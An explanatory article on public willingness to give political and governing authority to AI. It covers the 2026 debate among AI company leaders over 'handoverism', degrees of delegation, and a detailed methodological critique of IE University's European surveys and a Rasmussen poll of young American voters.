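# Public willingness to hand political and governing authority to AI

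## What handing authority to AI means, and how willingness is measured

Public willingness to hand political and governing authority to artificial intelligence (AI) is the readiness of ordinary people to let AI systems make decisions that elected or appointed officials now make, such as how to vote in a parliament, who receives a benefit or how high a tax should be. Polling firms, political scientists and psychologists study it, mostly through surveys, and their findings are hard to reconcile. IE University in Spain found that 51% of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an AI, but experiments usually find that people consider a decision less legitimate when AI alone makes it than when humans do. Some of this gap comes from the questions, because "authority" can mean anything from a say in one committee to permanent rule.

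### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems began to argue in public about handing authority to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, described a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more intelligent than any human). The report relied on unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions.

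Proponents of handing authority to AI argue that once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide is irrational and perhaps unethical. They make a similar argument about self-driving cars, saying that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less or stop. Critics call this position "handoverism". Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, borrows the essayist Scott Alexander's distinction between handoverism and "successionism", the belief that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. A handoverist still puts human interests first, but thinks AI might serve them best by being in control, provided it is "aligned", meaning that it reliably pursues what people want or need.

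Opponents say that people should keep control even if AI could do the job well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be content with a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed this on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects on democratic grounds, finding it hard to see what democracy would mean under a godlike AI, or at what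 point most of humanity would have consented to one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied belonging to the first camp and called the suggestion "absurd". He wrote that handing governance to AI is a "terrible idea", the same two words Altman used. He distinguished governing from completing a task (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*), and his view is mixed on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a fair inference from Amodei's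 writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the denial matches Amodei's public record and finds the Axios framing uncharitable, since AI agents that write code already make some decisions for the people who use them.

### Five degrees of delegation

Mowshowitz's complaint points to the main difficulty. "Some decision-making power" covers the coding agent and the godlike ruler alike. Delegation means giving another party power to decide on one's behalf, with or without the means to take it back, and it comes in degrees:

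1. **AI advises.** A minister asks a chatbot to summarise the evidence on rent control before making up her mind.
2. **AI proposes and people decide.** A model drafts a city's budget, and the council amends it and votes.
3. **AI decides single cases under review.** A program grants or refuses housing benefit, and an official can overrule it.
4. **AI holds some seats or a policy field.** An AI system casts a tenth of the votes in a parliament, or sets a country's interest rates, under a law that parliament can repeal.
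5. **AI governs generally and cannot be removed.** An AI system sets taxes, laws and defence policy, and no election or court can dismiss it.

The first two degrees are forms of hybrid decision-making, in which AI proposes or informs and elected or appointed people decide. Under the third, which depends on human oversight, a person reviews the system's decisions and can overrule them. The fifth differs from the others in revocability, that is, whether those who handed over a power can later withdraw it.

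Support for one degree is weak evidence of support for the next, because each step gives up something different. The argument from self-driving cars works at the third degree, where everybody agrees on the measure (injuries per mile, say) and can inspect the machine's record. A parliament that weighs pensions against schools has no such measure, because its members disagree about what counts as a good result. A voter can therefore consistently ride in a driverless taxi and reject an AI finance minister. A handoverist might reply that a sufficiently capable AI could work out what people value and act on that. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mills cites, imagines one possible economy of this kind, where AI systems distribute resources by a standard that could derive from human values. But this reply depends on the AI getting those values right, and voters who think it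 has got them wrong can repeal the law at the fourth degree but can do nothing at the fifth.

People who accept a high degree of AI authority may not accept the lower degrees. For example, someone who thinks that members of parliament are corrupt may want an AI to replace them but see no use in one that advises them.

The November dispute covers several of these degrees. Amodei said in a February interview that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which is something like the third degree. An economy in which AI allocates the rewards belongs at the fourth or beyond. Alexander's essay describes five versions of handover, which Parekh lists from "Kemalist AI" to "God". In the last, people who have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit, which is close to the fifth degree. Constantin (2026), in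 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's statement does not specify where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respect it.

Polls have the same gap. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI to stay under human control. This does not necessarily mean they would reject AI in parliament, since a respondent could want human control and also accept an AI in a few seats, as long as voters could take the seats back.

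All five degrees describe power that somebody grants, but people can also lose control without granting anything. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears any single catastrophe less than he fears finance and politics becoming too complicated for any human to understand. A survey about seats and ministries will not measure that kind of loss.

### Thinking AI better, trusting it, and wanting it in charge

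A pollster can ask whether AI would make better decisions than politicians, whether respondents trust AI, or whether AI should have the power to decide. A person can say yes to any one of these and no to the other two, but headline writers can easily treat all three as support for government by AI.

The belief that AI would decide better is a prediction about results, and a person can hold it while still wanting humans to decide. Amodei, in a remark that Mills quotes, foresees "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", including cases in which AI would choose better. Trust is a readiness to rely on something without checking it. Many people would trust a chatbot's advice on filling in a tax return but be appalled if it had the power to set their taxes. Wanting AI to have power is a view about who should rule, and people can hold it without much faith in AI. For example, a respondent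 who is furious with the government may tick "replace them with AI" in protest.

Some people expect AI to govern without wanting it to. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. He explained that people share the intuition that this is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good (Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other after superintelligence. If a survey included only a question about whether AI will govern, he would be counted among the enthusiasts.

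### Three grounds for accepting a decision

People may accept a political decision for different reasons. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished acceptance that comes from having a say from acceptance that comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt later added a third source, the quality of the process that leads from people's say to the results.

- **Input legitimacy** is acceptance of a decision because citizens had a say in it. Residents put up with the charge because they elected a council that had promised it.
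- **Throughput legitimacy** is acceptance because the process was fair and open. The council published its traffic data, heard shopkeepers and commuters on equal terms and gave its reasons.
- **Output legitimacy** is acceptance because the results are good. Traffic thins out and the air gets cleaner.

If an AI system imposed the same charge, the output might be as good or better. Throughput might be mixed, since the system takes no bribes and has no relatives who could profit, but residents may be unable to follow its reasoning or find anyone to argue with. The system is weakest on input because nobody voted for it, unless voters chose to give it the power and can take that power back.

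The two sides in November were largely arguing from different items on this list. The case for handing over authority is about output, such as fewer deaths and better cures. Teslo's question about consent is about input, as is Amodei's insistence that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Amodei supported this by comparing rule by AI with autocracy, arguing that even if concentrated power decides faster, speed does not justify it. Better performance by AI strengthens the argument about output but does not affect the one about input. Surveys can measure only perceived legitimacy, usually by asking how fair or acceptable a decision seems. Asking about each ground separately helps show whether people object to the results, the process or the sense of losing control.

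### What poll questions leave out

Most of the striking percentages come from questions about hypothetical proposals. Respondents answer in a few seconds, bear no consequences, and are rarely told who would build the AI or who could switch it off. They fill in those details themselves, so two people who both answer "yes" may be thinking of handing over different amounts of authority.

Small changes in wording matter a good deal. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Different pollsters and dates may account for part of that spread. Even within a single survey, similar questions get different answers. In a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, reported in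 *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, while 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

A leading preamble, text before the question that pushes respondents towards one answer, can shift results further. An example that encourages a yes is "Politicians are often slow and self-interested. Would you support giving some of their seats to an impartial AI?" The wording of the question itself can also encourage a no, as in "Should humanity surrender its free will to AI?" The dispute over the Axios headline was partly about that wording.

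The answer options also matter, because on a subject most people have never thought about, a survey without a "don't know" option can record hesitation as opinion. When Blue Rose asked about a world without work, 65% rejected it, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. Without the "unsure" option, those 15% would have had to choose, skip the question or quit, and the share in favour could have been anywhere from 20% to 35%.

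Survey results also depend on who answers. Many surveys use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer online surveys, instead of a random sample of the population. Pollsters weight these panels to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting cannot fully correct for traits they never measured, and people who join online panels may well be more comfortable with technology than the general population. Some panel members also click through carelessly to get paid. If one in ten respondents answers a yes-or-no question at random, those respondents alone contribute five percentage points of "yes", even for an outlandish proposal.

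### Margin of error

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance. For a proportion *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually quote it for *p* = 0.5. With 300 respondents, 0.5 × 0.5 / 300 is about 0.00083. Its square root is about 0.0289, which multiplied by 1.96 gives 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. A result of 51% from 300 people is therefore compatible with true support from about 45% to 57%, so it doesn't establish whether a majority exists. In an international survey with thousands of respondents, each country's figure may rest on only a few hundred. When two countries have 300 respondents each, the margin on the difference between them is about 8 points, so a 5-point gap may be due to chance.

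Quadrupling the number of respondents only halves the margin of error, which is about 2.2 percentage points for a sample of 2,000. The formula accounts only for chance error and assumes random sampling, which an opt-in panel does not provide. A larger sample also does not correct the bias from a loaded question.

### Experiments inside surveys

To find out why people answer as they do, researchers often run survey experiments, which randomly assign respondents different versions of a text or question. Half might read that a city council introduced a driving charge, and half that an AI system did, with every other word the same. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in average ratings that is too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the change of decision-maker.

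This is a comparative measure, but readers often take it as an absolute judgment. Suppose the council's decision scores 5.5 out of 7 for fairness and the AI's scores 4.8. The AI's score is lower but still above the midpoint of the scale. A finding that people judge AI decisions less legitimate is therefore compatible with a poll in which half of the public would tolerate them.

In a conjoint experiment, each respondent chooses between two arrangements, say for running a welfare office. Researchers randomly vary several features at once, such as who decides, whether a person can overrule the decision, how often the decision is wrong, and what the arrangement costs. From thousands of choices, they can work out how much each feature matters. If respondents pick 58% of the arrangements that include a human veto and 42% of those without one, the veto adds 16 points to an arrangement's chances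 of being chosen. The method suits questions about degrees of delegation because respondents have to trade accuracy against control instead of asking for both. The results are averages, so a minority that cares intensely about the veto can produce the same 16 points as a majority that mildly prefers it.

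## The IE University surveys of Europeans, 2019 to 2025

Some of the best-known figures on handing power to AI come from polls without experiments. The Center for the Governance of Change at IE University has published *European Tech Insights* every year since 2019. For each edition, it polls about 2,500 to 3,000 adults online, mostly about topics such as robots, privacy and big technology companies. In several editions it has also asked about giving AI some kind of authority, with different wording each time.

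| Year | What the centre asked about | Answers on offer | European share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI making important decisions about running the country | Degrees of favour and opposition | 25% |
| 2020 | AI "avatars" instead of politicians in parliament | Very or somewhat excited, somewhat or very worried | 23% |
| 2021 | Fewer parliamentarians, with their seats going to an algorithm | Strongly or somewhat in favour, somewhat or strongly against | 51% |
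| 2024 | An app that votes on one's behalf | Yes or no | 21% |
| 2025 | A flawless AI boss or a fallible human one | One or the other | 10% |

The figures in the last column are not a series, so they don't show that support doubled by 2021 and then collapsed. According to IE University's *European Tech Insights 2023* (2023), the centre writes new questions every year and repeats only one, on whether governments should limit automation by law, for comparison over time.

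### 2019: "important decisions"

In January 2019 the centre asked people how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". IE University's *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019) reports that 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. The wording is vague, since "important decisions" could mean anything from setting interest rates to going to war.

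The 2,576 respondents belonged to SurveyMonkey's opt-in panels in eight countries, and the centre matched them to each country's population by age and gender. Support was highest in the Netherlands (43%) and lowest in Portugal (19%). It was 31% in Germany and the UK, 29% in Ireland, 28% in Italy, 26% in Spain and 25% in France.

The centre aimed for 300 completed answers per country and gave the margin of error as 3%. That is too small. With 300 respondents the margin is 5.7 points, and to get it down to 3 points the centre would have needed

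n = 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,067

people in every country. The Dutch figure is far enough above the others that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the six countries between 25% and 31% are in effect tied.

The headline figure of 25% is lower than the average of the eight country figures, which is about 29% with or without weighting by population. The most likely explanation is that the headline figure counts people who skipped the question and the country figures leave them out. On another question in the same survey, about robots doing most human work, 14.5% gave no response. If about as many skipped the AI question, then 29% of those who answered would be 29 × 0.855 = 24.8% of all respondents, which rounds to the published figure. A question about whether technology will do more harm than good has a similar discrepancy, with an overall figure of 70% even though every age group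 was at 73% or above. IE University gives no non-response rate for the AI question, so this explanation is still a guess. If it is right, support was a quarter of all respondents and three in ten of those with an opinion.

Diego Rubio and Carlos Lastra wrote that gender, education and ideology did not affect people's willingness to hand authority to AI. Their chart appears to contradict this for gender and education, with 34% of men in favour compared with 25% of women, and 31% of graduates compared with 24% of non-graduates. The margin of error on such differences is about 3.5 points in a sample of this size, so both gaps are probably real.

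Rubio and Lastra thought that the result "probably" came from growing mistrust of governments and politicians. They published no question about trust that could test this, and the Dutch, who tend to trust their government more than most Europeans do, were the most in favour. They also described respondents as people who "would rather have an AI make policy decisions than politicians", but the question did not make that comparison. Somebody who is "somewhat in favour" of letting AI make important decisions may well want politicians to go on making most of them. News coverage repeated the comparison. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of people "would prefer" AI to make policy "instead of politicians", and the news site TechCentral likewise reported one in four choosing AI over politicians for key decisions.

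### 2020: an avatar for every voter

A year later the centre asked 2,883 adults in eleven countries, including China, the United States and Mexico, about a much more specific scheme. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2020* (2020) describes it as a suggestion by "some experts" to have "digital avatars instead of politicians". Each avatar would be an AI system that used a person's emails, browsing history and social networks to work out their political views, then voted in parliament on their behalf. Among Europeans, 23% were excited by this and 77% were worried, 45% of them "very worried".

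The question presented the avatars as a way to "advance direct democracy", and they are quite different from an AI that governs. An avatar is supposed to follow its owner's opinions, so in theory a parliament of avatars would give every citizen a vote on every law. A respondent could be excited about having more say than they have now, or worried about a machine reading their emails, without expressing a view on rule by AI.

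The idea excited 37% of people under 35, but fewer than 20% of those over 55. China was the outlier at 61%.

### 2021: seats for an algorithm

The figure of 51% comes from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), which polled 2,769 adults in January 2021, about 250 in each of nine European countries, the United States and China. The polling company Netquest and its affiliates had recruited the respondents into opt-in panels through social media, direct mail and referrals. The survey asked how they would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians in your country" and giving the seats to an AI algorithm with "access to your data to maximise your interests".

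This wording combines fewer politicians, AI in their seats, access to personal data and a promised result. Cutting the number of politicians is popular even without AI. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters backed cutting their parliament by more than a third, and four months later 59% of the Italians in this survey favoured the combined proposal. The data access probably put some people off. On another question in the survey, 41% of Europeans opposed facial recognition in daily life because they distrusted it or worried about privacy.

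"Maximise your interests" may be the most influential part, because it presents the outcome as settled. A respondent who accepts the premise is offered more of what she wants and has no reason to consider conflicts between her interests and her neighbour's, which are most of what a parliament deals with. The phrase also leaves unclear whether the algorithm is her personal representative, like the avatar of 2020, or one system for the whole country. A single question cannot separate the influence of each part of the wording, as a conjoint experiment could have.

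The question about the algorithm also had no "don't know" option, though many other questions in the same survey did. The share of Europeans who chose that option ranged from 11%, on voting by smartphone, to 41%, on whether Europe should side with the United States or China. If 11% had chosen it on the algorithm question, drawn proportionally from supporters and opponents, the result would have been 45% in favour and 44% against. If 41% had, it would have been about 30% to 29%.

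IE University wrote in its list of key findings that over half of Europeans "support replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms", which suggests an assembly with no people in it. But the survey question was only about reducing the number of parliamentarians, by an unspecified amount, so it belongs at the fourth degree of delegation, where AI holds some seats.

The country results, with the answers to a question about welfare payments from the same survey, were as follows.

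| Country | Strongly in favour of AI seats | Somewhat in favour | Total in favour | Would rather have AI decide their welfare payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 34% | 32% | 66% | 41% |
| Italy | 29% | 30% | 59% | 37% |
| Estonia | 10% | 46% | 56% | 37% |
| Poland | 20% | 35% | 55% | 31% |
| France | 18% | 34% | 52% | 24% |
| Sweden | 10% | 37% | 47% | 32% |
| Germany | 15% | 31% | 46% | 24% |
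| Netherlands | 6% | 38% | 44% | 22% |
| UK | 4% | 27% | 31% | 22% |
| Published European average | 16% | 35% | 51% | 30% |

The 51% is an unweighted average of nine national figures (456 / 9 = 50.7), so Estonia, with 1.3 million people, counts as much as Germany, with 83 million. Weighting each country by population lowers the average to 49.7%. That change is small, but the 51% figure is well known because it is above half. The choice of countries affects the average more than the weighting does. It would be 49% without Spain and 53% without the UK.

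The margin of sampling error is about plus or minus 2 percentage points for the nine countries combined and about 6 points for each country separately. Support is clearly above half only in Spain and Italy, and clearly below half only in the UK. In the other six countries, the results are too close to show which side had the majority. It is fairer to say that Europeans were evenly split on this question than that most supported it.

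Most of the support was also mild. Only 16% of respondents were strongly in favour, while about a quarter were strongly against. A majority of Estonians were in favour, but just one in ten were strongly so. Outside Europe, 40% of Americans were in favour, as were 75% of Chinese respondents, most of whom answered "somewhat".

Support for the idea was highest among people aged 25 to 34 (60%) and 35 to 44 (56%). It was 47% among those aged 18 to 24, the same as among the over-64s, and 48% and 43% in the two groups between 45 and 64. IE University emphasised that the younger generations were more open to the idea, but the 18 to 24 group was about as supportive as people over 44.

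The 51% may also be somewhat too high. The centre matched respondents to the population on age and sex but not on education, so the panels may have contained too many graduates, who had been more supportive in 2019.

### Why 25% to 51% is not a trend

Between 2019 and 2021 the centre changed the question, the panel provider and three of the countries. A general warming to AI would not easily explain the changes in the six countries that were in both surveys. Support rose from 26% to 66% in Spain, from 28% to 59% in Italy, from 25% to 52% in France and from 31% to 46% in Germany. In the UK it was 31% both times, and in the Netherlands it went from 43%, the highest of the six, to 44%, the second lowest.

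The 2021 question introduced the idea of a smaller parliament, which probably appealed much more in some countries than in others. This seems a more plausible explanation than Spaniards dramatically changing their minds about AI in two years while the British and Dutch did not change theirs at all.

The 2020 survey makes the problem clearer. Between the avatar question and the algorithm question, asked roughly a year apart, the favourable share rose from 23% to 51% in Europe, from 21% to 40% in the United States and from 61% to 75% in China. The change in wording is a likely cause, since three very different publics shifted in the same direction at once. The algorithm question did not mention emails or browsing history, and it proposed replacing only some politicians. It also required less enthusiasm, since a person can be "somewhat in favour" of a plan without being excited by it. Some of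 the rise may be real, because the pandemic affected all three places and moved much of daily life online, but these surveys cannot show how much.

### Seats in parliament and welfare payments

Half of Europeans would give parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but only 30% would rather have AI than a human decide on their welfare payments (see table). This looks like a contradiction, because deciding on welfare payments is a much smaller power. The share choosing AI was 33% for a work visa, 25% for a mortgage, and 20% or less for a medical diagnosis or a bail decision. These shares were low despite a leading preamble in AI's favour, which included the claim that AI "can make data-driven decisions with accuracy often surpassing humans".

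The format of the questions could explain much of the gap. On the seats question, people judged a single proposal, and anyone who found it tolerable could tick "somewhat in favour". On the welfare question, they had to choose between AI and a human. Someone who finds AI acceptable but prefers a human would count as a supporter on the first question and an opponent on the second. Many of the 35% who mildly supported AI seats may hold this view.

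The country figures fit this explanation. Spain had the most support on both questions, and the UK was at or near the bottom on both. Across the nine countries, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. So the questions seem to measure a similar attitude, but people need to hold it more strongly to agree with one than with the other.

The questions also differ in ways other than format. The welfare question was about "your" payments, so a mistake would cost the respondent money, while a few algorithms in parliament are a remote prospect. People may also think better of civil servants than of politicians. To separate these explanations, the centre would have had to assign respondents at random to one of the two formats and ask about the same decision in both.

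### 2024: an app that votes for you

Judging by IE University's own accounts, the parliamentary question did not return in the next two editions. The overview page for *European Tech Insights* describes the 2022 edition as covering the war in Ukraine, technology in democracy and emerging technologies, and mentions no result on AI in government. The 2023 edition had no question on AI governing. In its closest equivalent, 18% of respondents said they would trust an AI system more than a doctor if the two disagreed about a diagnosis.

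IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) surveyed 3,006 adults in ten European countries. It asked them to imagine an app that suggests election candidates based on their political opinions, then asked, "Would you trust this app to vote for you if it were possible?" Of those who answered, 21.2% said yes. The survey treated "don't know" as missing data, so the share of the whole sample was somewhat lower.

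Age made a large difference here, and support fell steadily instead of peaking among people in their thirties:

- 18–24: 34.8%
- 25–34: 34.0%
- 35–44: 28.5%
- 45–54: 17.7%
- 55–64: 12.6%
- 65 and over: 8.8%

The share ranged from 33.1% in Poland to 7.0% in the UK. Spain, which had led Europe in 2021 with 66%, was second from last with 10.5%.

The app is in one respect a smaller step than AI seats in parliament, because it would choose among human candidates using the voter's own opinions, and the voter could delete it before the next election. If respondents had been weighing how much power they were handing over and whether they could get it back, the app should have been more popular. It may have been less popular partly because it would take over the respondent's own vote, whereas the 2021 proposal took seats from politicians, and partly because the question no longer included a promise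 to "maximise your interests".

The centre then asked whether people were comfortable with AI making six kinds of public decision. Respondents could favour full automation, favour AI "with some human supervision", or oppose both.

| Decision | Fully automatic | With some human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting job seekers to opportunities | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Optimising city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
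| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Deciding who gets welfare, and how much | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Assessing eligibility for immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Determining eligibility for parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

Opposition triples from the top of the table to the bottom, as the decisions more directly affect a person's income, right of residence and liberty. Among people who would accept AI in some form, 69% wanted a human supervisor for job matching, and close to 80% wanted one for welfare, visas and parole. Britons were the most reluctant on nearly every task. They were the only public with a majority against AI in welfare decisions (61.0%), and 79.5% opposed it for parole.

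This is the closest the IE surveys come to measuring degrees of delegation separately. But "some human supervision" could mean an official who reads every file or one who signs off on a list of decisions with little review, and people who imagined the first might not accept the second. The middle option is also an easy choice for anyone who is undecided. Experiments that vary supervision at random, covered in a later section, give firmer evidence of its effect.

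The welfare results strengthen the case that question format explains a good part of the 2021 contradiction. In 2021, the centre made people choose between AI and a human, and 30% chose AI. In 2024, it offered supervision as an option, and 58.6% accepted AI in the same policy area, but only 12.4% would have let it work alone. Visas show a similar pattern. 33% chose AI in 2021 and 49.4% accepted it in 2024, but only a fifth of those who accepted it wanted full automation.

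In 2024, only 34.9% of respondents would trust an AI tool to summarise parliamentary debates accurately, although this is among the most modest political tasks it could do. Many of those who accepted AI in welfare offices must have doubted its summaries, and were presumably counting on the supervisor.

The centre also asked whether governments should get citizens' approval before using AI for these six purposes, and 86.5% said yes. In every country the figure was above 80%. This demand for input legitimacy came from supporters of AI as well as opponents. Since 58.6% accepted AI in welfare and only 13.5% saw no need for approval, at least 45% of respondents accepted AI in welfare but wanted citizens' approval first (58.6 − 13.5), which is more than three quarters of those who accepted it. However, the question was easy to agree with, because it did not specify whether approval would mean a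 referendum, a consultation or an ordinary vote in parliament, and respondents did not have to consider the delay or the cost. Most of them (60.9%) were not aware that their government used AI in public services.

IE University compared these answers with those of 47 public servants recruited by Apolitical, an online network for government workers. The public servants were often more favourable to AI, though only 5% would trust the voting app. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 14 points.

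The publicity for this edition departed somewhat from the survey questions. IE University's press release, *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections* (2024), takes its title from a question that did not mention AI. The centre told respondents that hackers "are getting better at breaking into computers" and asked how likely it was that hackers could change an election result, and 66.7% thought it somewhat or very likely. The centre also asked how AI would be used in elections, and 40.1% answered "mostly in a bad way". Davies (2024), in *Europeans don’t trust AI when it comes to elections*, nevertheless reported for Euronews that the "vast majority" of Europeans feared AI manipulation. Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational “AI divide”* led with the finding that one in three young Europeans would let an app vote for them, rather than the figure for all ages, which was one in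 five.

### 2025: the flawless boss

In October 2025 the centre polled 3,010 adults in the same ten countries and asked whether they would prefer "a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or an AI boss who is flawless". IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) reports that 90.3% chose the human and 9.7% chose the AI, with at least 84% choosing the human in every country. It also found that 81.2% would not let an AI manage their personal finances, and 77.2% wanted their children to learn only from human teachers, without any help from AI.

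The boss question presents the AI as flawless, yet nine in ten people still turned it down, so their objection can hardly be that it would do the job badly. Some may not have believed that an AI could be flawless, though. Others may have imagined a boss who never overlooks a late arrival, whereas a human manager's mistakes sometimes favour the employee.

The nine-in-ten figure for an AI boss may not hold for an AI government. People deal with a boss every day, and a boss can encourage them, listen to an excuse or write them a reference. Few citizens have that kind of relationship with a minister. Respondents also probably compared the AI with managers they had known, whereas people asked about parliament are likely to compare an AI with politicians in general. "Flawless" also has a clearer meaning for a boss with agreed targets than for a government.

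Some differences ought to make people warier of an AI government than of an AI boss. Resigning from a job is much easier than leaving a country. Employees also do not usually elect their managers, so an AI boss would not take away a vote, but people still rejected it.

IE University gave these results the heading "AI meets a wall of skepticism" and described them as "signs of growing distrust of automation" where care, judgment or responsibility is involved. The figures show scepticism, but they do not show that it is growing, because the 2025 edition gives no earlier result for any of the three questions.

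## American polls on letting AI make policy, define rights and command armies

Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, the polling company Rasmussen Reports asked 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39 whether an advanced AI system should control most public policy, decide what rights people have, and command the world's largest militaries. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Illinois, sponsored the poll. Forty-one percent supported giving AI control of most public policy, and support for the other two proposals was only slightly lower (Rasmussen Reports, *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 2025).

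### Three proposals

Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full wording of the proposals. The first was to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". The second was to revise the Constitution so that AI could "determine the rights that belong to individuals and families", including rights over speech, religious practices and property. The third was to have AI control "all of the world's largest militaries".

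| Answer | Policy | Rights | Militaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Somewhat support | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Somewhat oppose | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| Strongly oppose | 34% | 38% | 40% |
| Not sure | 10% | 9% | 9% |

Opponents outnumbered supporters on all three proposals, by 49% to 41% on policy, 56% to 36% on rights and 56% to 35% on the militaries. The gap was wider among people with strong views. On rights and on the militaries, strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by about two and a half to one. The Washington Times (2025) overstated the opposition when it reported that at least six in ten respondents opposed the proposals. That figure is roughly right only if unsure respondents count as opponents.

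The policy proposal falls between the fourth and fifth degrees of delegation. Human lawmakers would keep a minority of decisions, and the question does not specify whether voters could ever take back the rest. The other two proposals are closer to the fifth degree. An AI that defines people's rights could also decide whether they have a right to remove it, and nobody could overrule an AI that commanded every large army.

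### Who supported them

Rasmussen Reports also published the results for dozens of subgroups. These are the shares who strongly or somewhat supported each proposal:

| Group | Respondents | Policy | Rights | Militaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 718 | 46% | 39% | 38% |
| Women | 778 | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| Aged 18–24 | 374 | 48% | 39% | 40% |
| Aged 25–29 | 359 | 53% | 42% | 37% |
| Aged 30–34 | 389 | 36% | 34% | 32% |
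| Aged 35–39 | 374 | 27% | 28% | 30% |
| Conservative | 509 | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate | 460 | 45% | 34% | 33% |
| Liberal | 446 | 28% | 25% | 24% |

Support for AI control of policy was almost twice as high among people in their late twenties as among people in their late thirties. The difference between conservatives and liberals was just as large, at 27 points, and the press release and news coverage both highlighted the 55% support among conservatives. Party made much less difference, with 46% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats in favor, which is odd if conservatism makes people want AI to control policy.

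### What the wording assumes

Each question opened with a leading preamble that gave no argument against the proposal. Before the policy question, respondents read that progress in AI was "causing some to suggest that AI take a more influential role in society", and that many Americans were unhappy with how effective their officials and politicians were. Before the rights question, they read that many Americans were dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. The military question began by mentioning wars that "continue to rage around the world".

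All three proposals also depend on the condition "if AI continues to improve", without specifying what it would improve at. Someone who pictures a wise and honest system can say yes without wanting any current AI to have power. The military question also gives the AI "the express purpose of reducing the number of people who die from war". Supporters may be endorsing that purpose more than the means, since the question doesn't suggest that the AI might fail or pursue something else.

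Rasmussen Reports did not ask anyone the questions without the preambles, so their effect is unknown. It could have measured the effect by showing a random half of the sample only the bare proposal. Each group would have had about 748 people, enough to detect an effect of 5 points or more. Other features of the poll could have lowered support. The phrase "take power away from most human lawmakers" sounds drastic, and respondents could say they were not sure, an option that IE University left out of its 2021 question about parliamentary seats.

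Six months earlier, Heartland had used a preamble that gave voters reasons to restrain AI rather than empower it. Respondents in the May poll of 1,067 likely voters of all ages read that the spread of AI "raises serious concerns about how AI might treat people", and were then asked about a law that would impose requirements on developers (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2025). In the same poll, 72% were very or somewhat concerned about AI (Rasmussen Reports, *Toplines*, 2025).

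### The sponsor's interpretation

The Heartland Institute (2025) announced that many young voters were "ready to hand unprecedented authority to artificial intelligence". Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland centre that ran the poll, saw an "AI strong man mentality" among young people who had lost faith in traditional institutions, and called the trajectory dangerous. Rasmussen Reports wrote that over a third of under-40s would let AI "replace the U.S. Constitution and the Supreme Court". The question was about revising the Constitution and did not propose abolishing the Court.

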